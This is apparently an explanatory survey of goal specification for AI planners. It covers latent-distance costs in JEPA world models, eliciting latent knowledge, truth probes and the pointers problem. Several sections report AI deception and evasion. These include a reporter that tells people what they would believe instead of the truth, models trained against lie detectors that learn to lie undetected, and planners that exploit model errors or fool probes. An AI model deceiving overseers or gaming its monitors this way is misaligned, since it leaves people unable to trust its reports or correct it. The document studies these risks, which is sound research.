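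Barbeau and colleagues tested LAGO in a grid world with water that the agent cannot leave once it enters. For goals ten steps away, LAGO succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated the same demonstrations directly. LAGO also did better than planners that scored imagined pictures with a separate vision-language model, even though those planners could use the true dynamics. On the longest cube-moving tasks, the imitation policy did better, with 45% against LAGO's 29% and 40% against LAGO's 11%. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting grasps.

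The user supplies only a sentence, such as a request to put the red dot at given coordinates. The goal the planner derives from it depends on which scenes followed similar sentences in the demonstrations. Experts had to complete such tasks, and someone had to label the demonstrations, before the sentence could work as a goal.

### LeCun's built-in cost

LeCun set out the design behind the JEPA planners in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent does not wait for an outsider to supply a goal image. It has a cost module that assigns each predicted state s a total cost

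C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The intrinsic cost (IC) is hard-wired, so learning cannot change it. It can include basic drives, such as maintaining the energy supply, and terms meant to make the agent sociable or safe. The trainable critic (TC) estimates the agent's future intrinsic cost. It learns from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them. The configurator, another module, adjusts the weights of the terms to suit the current task.

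Fixing the intrinsic cost in advance prevents the agent from learning it wrongly, but it brings back Hibbard's difficulty of writing a utility function before the model exists. A designer can specify a cost for low battery in advance because a sensor measures the battery level directly. But one term LeCun suggested rewards the agent when it perceives joy in nearby people, and to write that term, the designer would first have to find how the learned latent state represents joy.

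Engineers have since built much of the rest of LeCun's proposal. *VJEPA* (2026) traces action-conditioned JEPA models that plan in latent space back to it. V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA all have the encoder, the predictor and the search over actions. Each measures distance to a goal that someone supplies for the task, and none has an intrinsic cost. Critics have reappeared in a narrower role, estimating how hard a given goal is to reach. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) shapes the latent space so that distances approximate a value function for reaching the goal, and Sommer and Schilling train a separate critic to estimate the number of steps to the goal. LeCun's critic would estimate future intrinsic cost, which these systems do not define.

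### The TwoRoom experiments

All the goal-image planners assume that states close together in latent space are close together in the world. TwoRoom is simple enough to check this directly. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and description. The rebuilt model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the model reached 84% and 14%.

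A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), ruled out the predictor as the cause of the problem in the rebuilt model. Errors accumulate as a model looks further ahead, but even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

The problem was the cost. Singh encoded images of known positions and compared the latent distance between them with the true distance:

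| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The overall correlation between latent and actual distance was only 0.43. Latent distance is a poor guide to actual distance beyond 40 units, stops rising at about 80 and falls beyond about 120, so a planner that minimizes it can move a distant dot further from its goal. Consistent with this, the dot finished further from the goal than it had started in 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals. The weights from Maes and colleagues have the same defect, with a correlation of 0.39.

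The goal depends on the dot's position, which the latent state contains almost exactly, but the stated objective doesn't use it. Singh fitted a linear probe to the latent states of 350 images. On 150 other images, the probe recovered the position with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units.

Singh then replaced the planner's cost function without changing the encoder or predictor. One replacement uses the probe to decode the predicted and goal positions, then measures the distance between them. The other is a small network that estimates how many steps apart two latent states are. It learns from pairs of frames in the same recording and needs no position labels.

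| Weights and goals | Latent distance | Decoded position | Learned steps-to-reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, 25 steps away | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's, 100 steps away | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Maes and colleagues', 100 steps away | 14% | 70% | 34% |

On Singh's weights, the learned cost did best even though it tracked straight-line distance less closely than the probe did (a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99). It did best because it reflects the wall between the rooms. For two points a given distance apart, the learned cost was on average 24% higher if the wall separated them. The distance between decoded positions doesn't account for the wall, and squared latent distance was 4% lower across it. A planner's cost should reflect the number of steps remaining, which may be large even when the straight-line distance through the wall is short.

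On the weights from Maes and colleagues, the order reverses. The learned cost was first trained only on latent states encoded from real images, but a planner applies it to predicted states. With Singh's predictor, this mattered little because the predictions were accurate enough, and the cost's average error was 3% higher on predicted states. With the less accurate predictor from Maes and colleagues, it was 74% higher. Singh retrained the cost network on predicted states as well, which cut the increase to 11%, but planning success still reached only the 34% in the table. The linear probe tolerated the same prediction errors much better. A learned cost adds another model that can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the planner's search produces many of them.

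Across the four sets of weights that Singh examined, the better latent distance ranked true distances, the higher the success rate on distant goals. Singh adds that success fell as prediction accuracy rose, but the figures only partly support this. The least accurate predictor reached 80% of distant goals, but the most accurate reached 26%, more than the 14% reached by the less accurate predictor from Maes and colleagues.

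Zholus and colleagues found the opposite in RoboJEPA, where models with lower prediction error planned better. The two findings are probably compatible, because Singh's four models each learned their own encoder, while all the RoboJEPA models use the same frozen one, so latent distances keep the same meaning as prediction improves. Even in RoboJEPA, the relationship was weak on a task that required reaching around an obstacle, until the researchers trained the models on longer predictions.

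These results come from one small environment, with a single training run for each set of weights and 50 trials for each reported number. The models also differed in several training details at once, so Singh cannot say why the latent distances level off. A position probe is available only because position is a simple quantity that the simulator provides.

Sommer and Schilling give a general reason not to trust latent distance. They proved that perfect prediction does not determine which of two goals is nearer in latent space, provided that the goals lie in different directions. For example, if the current state is at (0, 0), goal A at (3, 0) and goal B at (0, 4), then A is nearer. Halving the second coordinate of every encoder and predictor output keeps the predictions perfect but moves B to (0, 2), which makes B the nearer goal. LeWorldModel's Gaussian term discourages this rescaling because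 it pushes the encoder's outputs toward equal spread in every direction, but equal spread does not make distances correspond to numbers of steps. Ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot exactly represent an irreversible change, such as a robot knocking a glass off a table.

Sommer and Schilling's experiments confirm part of Singh's result but also show its limits. When the cross-entropy method planned with LeWorldModel, a learned critic raised success from 13% to 73% on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away. With PLDM, another world model, the critic did not improve success on these goals (52% before, 49% after). It lowered LeWorldModel's success from 99% to 88% on a task in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target pose. Latent distance already worked well on that task, so a learned replacement could mostly add errors. A search method that Sommer and Schilling trained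 for the purpose reached 94% on the distant TwoRoom goals with PLDM and the same critic, so the critic was usable there and the cross-entropy search was the weak part.

A planner using LeWorldModel exploited errors in the model's predictions. In a cube-moving task, the model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. The planner chose such grasps because their predicted outcomes scored well. Retraining the model on these failures reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

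### Measuring whether a cost ranks plans correctly

Singh's comparison needs the true distance between states. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, propose a test closer to what a planner does, which is to choose among plans. They call a latent space information-sufficient if probes can read the quantities relevant to the task from it. It has decision-metric alignment if, for any two plans i and j,

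c_lat(i) < c_lat(j) exactly when c_real(i) < c_real(j),

where c_lat is the cost in latent space and c_real is the cost after carrying out the plan in the environment. Only the order matters, because the planner keeps the cheapest plans whatever their exact scores.

The Plan-Real Spearman score measures how closely ranking plans by latent distance matches ranking them by their results in the simulator. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, 64 random plans are scored twice, once by latent distance and once by running them in the simulator. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over the 30 pairs. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. A second measure repeats the comparison at different stages of the planner's search.

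Wang and colleagues then trained a variant of LeWorldModel with two auxiliary networks. One infers the action that led from one latent state to the next, and the other predicts a demonstrator's action from the current and goal states. Both are used only during training, and the planner still uses plain latent distance. After one pass through the data for a block-pushing task, the variant succeeded 93% of the time and the original 49%. The two models' probe scores for state and action information differed by no more than 0.03 in R², so a designer who checked only what the latent state contained would have rated them about equal.

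The Plan-Real score rose from 0.28 to 0.41, but that increase does not explain the whole gain. A version with only the first auxiliary network scored 0.42 and succeeded 64% of the time. The gap also narrowed with more training. The full variant reached 99% after ten passes, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel.

Rank agreement also disappears late in the search. For the original model it was 0.40 among random plans, 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final best candidates, and it was close to zero at that last stage for every variant. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason. Suppose that the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L, and that the predictor's final error is at most ε. Latent distance is then certain to rank plan i ahead of plan j if

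μ · c_real(j) > L · c_real(i) + 2ε.

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, a plan of real cost 1 is certain to rank ahead of any plan that costs more than 3, but may rank behind one that costs 2. The search removes the clearly bad plans first, and the remaining plans are too close in cost for the condition to hold. A planner that uses latent distance can therefore find the right region and then choose almost at random within it. That may be good enough for pushing a block, where replanning corrects small mistakes, but it would be less acceptable where the best and second-best plans differ in something important.

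The evidence comes from four short simulated tasks, with one training run per configuration. The test requires running each plan and scoring the outcome, so it can only check a cost function against a goal that someone already knows how to measure.

Other groups have corrected the distance measure in different ways. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, tie latent states to physical configuration and motion during training, and report 100% success on TwoRoom. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) leaves the latent state unchanged and measures distance only in the part that matters for planning. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) keeps the usual distance at the end of the imagined path and adds a learned cost for the whole path. This cost is trained on comparisons between better and worse paths. The training procedure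 constructs the worse paths automatically, from mismatched goals, altered paths and failed runs, so the comparisons do not record human preferences.

### What a better cost still lacks

Even a perfect estimate of how many steps it takes to reach a goal would not determine which goal a planner should pursue. That choice hardly comes up in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, for example, take each goal image from a held-out demonstration, so every goal is a scene that the robot can reach and that resembles the training data.

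Outside a benchmark, someone has to produce the picture. This is easy for a cup on a shelf but impossible for the heated room, because a photograph of the room at 21 °C looks the same as one at 15 °C. A single picture also cannot express "don't let the room fall below 19 °C overnight", because that goal applies to the whole night, not just its final moment. Pictures also specify too much, since the position of the arm, the shadows and every other object in view can affect the distance even when they are irrelevant to the goal.

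These planners are also limited because their goals are about observations, even though the formula contains only latent states. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel compute the goal's latent state from one image, and they train their predictors to match the encoding of the next image. The planner's score therefore depends only on how a future image will look. A wax apricot that looks real on camera gets the same score as a real one, even if the agent put it there itself. A more accurate distance measure would not help, because the distance from the wax apricot to the goal image is already zero.

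A supplied reward can cover hidden quantities and whole paths, as long as someone can compute it. For the heated room, a thermometer and a few lines of code are enough to compute it. No comparable instrument measures whether the tenant is content or whether a repair was done properly. LAGO's instructions make goals easier to state, but they depend on demonstrations in which an expert has already succeeded and someone has recognised the success.

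Singh's decoded-position cost may offer an alternative to specifying goals with pictures or rewards. It ties the objective to one quantity that the model represents, regardless of how the rest of the scene looks. To fit the probe, Singh needed images labeled with positions, which the simulator supplied without error. For the apricot or the tenant, the labels would have to come from an observer who can make mistakes.

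## Finding the intended variable inside a model

A planner can score outcomes by one variable of its model only if a designer can find that variable. In TwoRoom, a simulator supplies correct labels, but without one, finding the variable is hard even when everyone agrees on what the goal means.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* isolates the difficulty by considering an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the designer has no dispute about values to settle. (New physics could change what "carbon atom" refers to, which is a separate problem.) The designer still has to find the diamonds in whatever model of the world the agent has learned.

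### Diamonds inside an arbitrary program

Suppose the agent is AIXI-tl, a finite version of the theoretical agent AIXI. Its hypotheses about the world are all programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and predicts what the agent's webcam will send. Like AIXI, the agent favors short programs that have predicted well.

The designer knows what a program's outputs mean because they have to match the webcam's signal bit for bit, but the program's internal representation doesn't have to follow any particular format. One good predictor might store a list of atoms and their bonds, and another might store only how matter is spread over a grid. A function that counts diamonds in the first would return nonsense when applied to the second. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a universe, finds an advanced civilisation there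 and induces it to predict the webcam. If that program contains a diamond count at all, the count is somewhere in the thoughts of the simulated inhabitants. There is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in a successful predictor, so the designer can only give AIXI-tl goals about the webcam signal, and pictures of diamonds would satisfy those goals.

Arbital suggests allowing only hypotheses written in a language with explicit objects, categories and causes. The designer could then search the best hypothesis for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for objects that are each bound to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron. But a language rich enough to describe the real world can also describe a computer running some other program, and the diamonds might be hidden in that program.

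In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the puzzle comes from defining diamond by hand in the agent's own terms. He argued that an agent that learned its concepts from perception could use the same learning process to find them again when its model of physics changed. He agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to approach it.

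### Fitting a probe to labelled examples

Learning from examples is much more practical with a neural network than with AIXI-tl's programs. A trained network has the same units in the same places for every input, and anyone who has the weights can record what those units do. The designer doesn't have to decipher the network. She can collect examples with and without a diamond, record the activations h for each, and train a linear probe

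p(diamond | h) = σ(w · h),

where w is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The planner then scores each predicted state by the probe's output.

There are good reasons to expect the model to represent a variable that the probe can find. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features as Rewards* that training a model on a data distribution encourages it to represent the hidden variables that generate the data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which linear probes recovered correct answers from language models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

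A good fit is weak evidence that the probe has found the right variable. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit any labelling of up to 4,096 linearly independent examples, even a random one. Testing on new examples of the same kind exposes these accidental fits, but it won't reveal that a probe reads the wrong variable if that variable matches the intended one on every example of that kind.

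### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a variable in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A predictor takes the first part of a camera recording and a sequence of actions, works out what will happen, and outputs the rest of the video. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

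If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its internal state must reflect the hacking somehow. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts. The obvious method adds a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, perhaps ones where a weak AI operates the vault.

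At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator computes its answer from the variables that represent the diamond. A human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Reliable human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
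| A thief carries it out in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief visibly covers the camera with a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera without trace | None | No | Yes |

The two reporters have the same training loss because the last row never appears in the training data. Mislabelled cases would favor the human simulator, just as the wax apricots favored the sensory stand-in. The learner in that example had only sensor readings, whereas the reporter has access to a state that contains the right answer. Even so, its training does not favor using that answer.

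Christiano and colleagues count only clear failures, so they don't have to define knowledge in general. A failure is clear when the question has a plain meaning, the answer is definitely wrong, and the model used the true fact to make its prediction.

### Better labels and their limits

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

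The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws, she knows which one she used, while an observer may never think of it. Her labels rule out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that checks for all hundred flaws using everything people understand. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to people.

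AI assistants could help people understand more. However, some knowledge may take fewer resources to acquire by training a large network than by any process that also explains it. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the resources needed by a system that can explain why. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but it might have no variable for "diamond". They would then have an excellent predictor but still no way to label its states.

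### Penalties on the reporter

A training penalty might separate the two reporters if the labels can't. Each penalty in the table targets something the human simulator seems to require but the direct translator does not.

| Penalty on | Why it might favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs no complete model of a person | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex than a person |
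| Computation time | It reuses inferences that the predictor has already made | If the human inferences in training are easy, their cost stays fixed while translation becomes slower in larger predictors |
| Reading late variables | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the video | What a person will believe may be settled before the theft is |
| Working with many predictors | It breaks when the predictor's variables change | A simulator can check which predictor it has and output nonsense for any other |
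| Inconsistent answers | It describes one world throughout | A simulator can choose answers that pass the consistency checks |

In the late-variable counterexample, a careful thief first hacks the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens. He will steal the real diamond only if he is sure that nobody will notice. Once he has hacked the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save work by stopping there and answering "yes".

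Christiano and colleagues' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then held a contest. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a perfect fake and a human simulator does not. But a reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI reconstruct the state. A reporter can earn that reward by secretly encoding the state in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

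Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. A human simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" once the screen rises too fast for the camera to catch, while a direct translator answers "no" throughout. The proposal fails if the predictor's state changes abruptly. If the state resembles a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

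These counterexamples rule out a guarantee but don't show that a real network would learn the human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that some method works in the worst case. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the same two reporters. It trains a language model under supervision of varying quality, so that at deployment the model can behave as if an ideal evaluator were supervising it. Doing so also requires the model to extrapolate beyond any evaluator used in training.

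### The argument over automated ontology identification

A more general argument concerns whether any automatic method could succeed. Suppose a method takes a predictor and some cases that people can label, and always finds a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". Suppose the reporter also correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not label. The designer can add that case to the labelled set and repeat the process with a new predictor. Combining the reporters is safe because none of them gives a false "yes". If suitable predictors never run out, the process can continue until it has answered every case.

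A small set of labels probably can't settle every unfamiliar case, because the answer can depend on what people value. A diamond rebuilt as its mirror image is still a diamond for any purpose an owner is likely to have. A dog rebuilt the same way would look healthy but then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. Whether the operation left the dog "healthy" depends on why the owner asked, and labels for ordinary dogs contain no information about that.

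The argument is not an impossibility proof. It assumes an endless supply of predictors whose states contain what the next reporter needs, and nobody has shown that repeating the process would ever cover all cases. A reporter can also leave ambiguous questions unanswered, so a planner can still choose plans with clear outcomes. The invisible theft is unambiguous, because the diamond is gone even though people can't see that it is. The argument therefore counts against a method meant to extend every human concept without error, but much less against one that only has to detect a stolen diamond.

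### How probes perform on unfamiliar cases

Researchers have trained many probes on language models to separate true statements from false ones. They usually measure success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They may have been detecting something like whether the city and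 country match, which coincides with truth in every training sentence but is the opposite of truth when the sentence contains "not".

Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but a designer would need labelled negations to choose those layers. Probes also transferred less well to statements that took several steps to check, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany or working out a sum with three operations. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found a similar limit with probes that read only the question and predict whether the model will answer it correctly. These probes transferred to new subjects better than classifiers that used the text alone, but no method predicted success on arithmetic reasoning well.

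Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came closer to separating truth from what a person expects to hear. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. Ying and colleagues then tried two harder tests:

- In the first, the model answered a science question, then met the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The experimenters counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.
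- In the second, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a false statement was what the user expected.

On both tests the AUROC was about 0.55, little better than guessing. On the second test, the probes' scores followed neither truth nor expectation. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a more general direction existed in the activations. Finding it required labels from the cases where the other probes had failed, which in the SmartVault would be the thefts nobody can see.

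Further training can also change where a model represents the variable. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected Llama 70B's agreement with mistaken users with an AUROC of 0.74 before it was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. A variable that probes can read also does not necessarily drive behavior. Pushing the activations along the most general truth direction made the model slightly worse at favoring correct answers, while pushing along narrower directions made it better.

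### Training against a probe

Using a probe as an objective is a harder test of it than using it to monitor a model. Prasad and colleagues used probes as an objective to reduce false claims by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled Gemma's claims and its attempted corrections, and probes on Gemma learned to predict these labels. The probes' outputs then served as the reward for training Gemma to retract or correct its own errors.

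The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate. The change in the model's unaided writing contributed 10 of the 58 points. The reduction did not come simply from Gemma making fewer claims. The corrections were still improving when the probes chose from 256 attempts.

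During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could influence them only through its text. Prasad and colleagues found that this kept the model from evading the probes, but say that it might not under further optimisation. Gemini also judged the final results, using much the same procedure that produced the training labels. A model that had learned to produce text that Gemini judges correct would therefore get similar scores to one that had become accurate. Manual audits provide some protection, as long as the auditors can find errors that Gemini misses.

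Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of them. They then trained models on simulated human preferences that favored an undetected lie over the truth, and the truth over a detected lie.

The results depended on the training method. Some models learned by generating and comparing their own answers. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, these models came to deceive in more than 85% of their answers and mostly escaped detection. When it caught 95%, only 8% of their answers were lies. Learning from a fixed set of answers, which gives a model less chance to discover what the detector misses, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Keeping the model close to an honest original also helped.

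Like Cundy and Gleave's models, a planner that uses a probe as its objective has an incentive to fool the probe. A plan that fools the probe scores as well as one that works and may be easier to find. A commenter on *ARC's first technical report* notes that controlling an observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world.

### A good probe and a rare success

A very accurate probe can approve mostly bad plans, even without any pressure to evade it. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 keeps the diamond safe, and that the probe approves all of these plans and one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of ten million plans, it would approve the 100 that succeed and about 10,000 that fail. A planner that picks at random from the approved plans therefore has about a 1% chance of picking a good one.

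In general, if p is the share of plans that succeed and f the share of failures that the probe approves,

share of approved plans that succeed = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

On a test with equal numbers of good and bad plans, this probe would be right 99.95% of the time. But f would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for even half of the approved plans to be good. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 correctly labelled bad plans, and the probe would have to approve none of them.

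A second probe helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rate, only about 10 of the 110 plans approved by both probes would be bad. But two probes trained on labels from the same people may both approve bad plans that those people mistake for good ones. If the second probe approves just one in ten of the bad plans that the first approved, 1,000 bad plans remain and only 9% of the approved plans are good.

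Picking at random is also an optimistic assumption, because a planner searches for the states that score highest, however unusual they are. The labels constrain a linear probe only near ordinary cases, but its score keeps rising along one direction of the latent space, far beyond the states in its training data.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes when the damage is severe. The measured score is M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, stronger selection for high scores still improves the outcome. As extreme errors become more common, stronger selection first stops helping and then makes the outcome worse. The mathematical results the paper draws on cover particular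 families of distributions, so they don't show which case applies to a given probe.

### Whether milder optimisation is enough

One reply is that the planner need not search so hard. It could choose at random among the approved plans, consider fewer plans, or stay close to what people already do. With the same probe, the first option gives very different results depending on how hard the task is:

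| Plans that truly succeed | Approved plans that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |

On the easy task, limiting the number of plans searched works well. Suppose that bad plans approved by mistake always get the highest scores. A planner that takes the top-scoring plan out of 50 will pick one of these bad plans about 4% of the time, and the 50 will nearly always include a good plan. If it searches 5,000 plans, it will pick one of these bad plans 99% of the time.

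On the hard task, limiting the search doesn't help. A search over 1,000 plans has only a 1% chance of including a good plan, but a 63% chance of including at least one bad plan that is mistakenly approved. People are most likely to want a powerful planner for tasks like this, where few plans work and they can't find one themselves.

Cundy and Gleave's experiments partly support the reply. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough pull toward the original model brought deception close to zero, while a weak pull left about 90% of answers deceptive. They could find the right strength because they knew which answers were lies. They also doubt that such a strong pull is practical for the largest models, whose developers use weaker and weaker ones.

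Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because measuring the error ξ requires knowing the true goal G. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation and leave a safety margin. However, without a way to measure the error, developers also cannot tell how much margin is enough.

A probe is more useful as a filter than as the final target. In the diamond example, it reduces ten million plans to 10,100, so a reliable but resource-intensive check would have to examine about 100 plans for each good one it found. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more resource-intensive verifier when a probe's output is uncertain, although that would miss the plans the probe misclassifies with high confidence. Both approaches require someone who can carry out the more demanding check, which for the invisible theft means understanding what the predictor's state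 represents.

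## Human goals are stated in human concepts

A young child and an adult can both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about how to do it. If the adult pours equal amounts into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, the child will think the tall glass holds more. The adult's goal depends on the concept of volume, which the child doesn't have yet. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Concept Alignment* to argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values.

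The guarded diamond avoids this difficulty because "diamond" has a definition in terms of carbon atoms. Most goals use words such as "healthy", "fair" or "comfortable", which have no such definition. The tenant in the heated room wants to be comfortable, and comfort is a variable in her model of herself and other people. An AI might predict her behavior very well and still have no variable that matches comfort.

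### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what the variables in a person's model refer to outside that model, if anything. He represents the person as an ideal reasoner whose world model is a network of variables X, with arrows from causes to effects. She chooses the action a that maximizes

E[ u(X) | a ],

where u is her utility function and her own model supplies the probabilities. Real people are less consistent than this, but the idealization makes the AI's task easier, so any difficulty that remains does not come from human irrationality. The argument has five steps:

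1. People value things they cannot observe. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if she will never find out. Her utility is therefore not a function of her sense data.
2. She values people, trees and cars, not arrangements of molecules. People had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, so a complete physical description of the world is not the input to her utility function either.
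3. People, trees and cars are latent variables that she infers, and her sense data may not determine them. A happy smile and a forced one can look the same.
4. She cares about the true values of these variables, not her estimates. An AI that tricks her into thinking her friend is happy has not given her what she wants.
5. The variables belong to her model, which may be wrong. Some of them may correspond to nothing in the world or in the AI's model.

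Steps 4 and 5 are in tension. Step 4 requires the AI to use a variable's true value rather than her estimate of it, but by step 5 the variable may have no true value outside her model. If the AI adopts her model, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly, but a more accurate model may lack the variables her utility function takes as inputs. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the variables in her model, and to define what "correspond" means.

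Wentworth thinks some human concepts could also appear in a very different model of the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with such a model could notice the same pattern, because it helps with prediction.

### Unreported atrocities, strangers and ghosts

Wentworth's opening example is an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. She would hate this, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. When she sees mass graves, the pictures mostly come from news broadcasts, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she wants killings to stay out of the news. Her rankings fit that reading better than the intended one,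 just as the mislabelled apricots fit the sensory stand-in better.

One fix is for the AI to describe its possible actions and have her rank them. She would then estimate E[u(X) | a] herself, before anything could distort the evidence. But this works only if her model accurately predicts all the important effects of each action. Her model must also be able to represent the action. Wentworth notes that a premodern thinker could not have fit genetic engineering into his picture of the world.

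The case of people she will never meet shows how little her behavior reveals. Suppose her utility is u = v + w·h, where v covers everything her choices affect, h is the happiness of strangers whom she cannot influence, and w is how much she cares about them. For any two actions a and b, the expected value of h is the same, so

E[u | a] − E[u | b] = E[v | a] − E[v | b].

The weight w has dropped out, so she will make the same choices whether it is large, zero or negative. An AI that acts on a larger scale may well affect those strangers, and its best plan will then depend on w. The argument covers only what her choices reveal, so she could still tell the AI that she cares about strangers. She doesn't need to have thought about these particular people, because her model can add variables for them when a question about them comes up.

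The third case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. What should an AI do for her if there are no ghosts? One natural answer is "nothing", since no ghost is unhappy. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agrees that this version is too easy and offers a harder one. He imagines a society where people try to please their ancestors' ghosts, and this explains why they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. A member who learned that there were no ghosts might keep those values without the explanation. She might instead keep only the values that never depended on ghosts, such as physical pleasure and beauty, or try to work out case by case what she would have valued anyway.

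If a person already knows how she would react, an AI could learn this along with the rest of her beliefs. It is harder when she doesn't trust her own reaction and would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, before anyone treated it as her real view. A better translation between her model and the AI's would not resolve this, because she has not yet decided what her view is.

### Five separate difficulties

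People use "the pointers problem" for several related problems, which Demski separates:

| Difficulty | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | A definition of what a person would think if she could evaluate options better |
| Compressed pointer | A short specification that makes a system learn her values without already containing them |
| Identifiability | Evidence that singles out her values among all those that fit her behavior |
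| Ontology mismatch | A way to serve her values using a model that lacks her variables |
| Manipulation | Something that stops the system from changing her values to make them easier to satisfy |

The unreported genocide is mainly a problem of amplified values, since she would have ranked that world low if she could have examined all of it. The strangers are a problem of identifiability. Ghosts are a case of ontology mismatch, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main subject. All five problems matter because of Goodhart's law.

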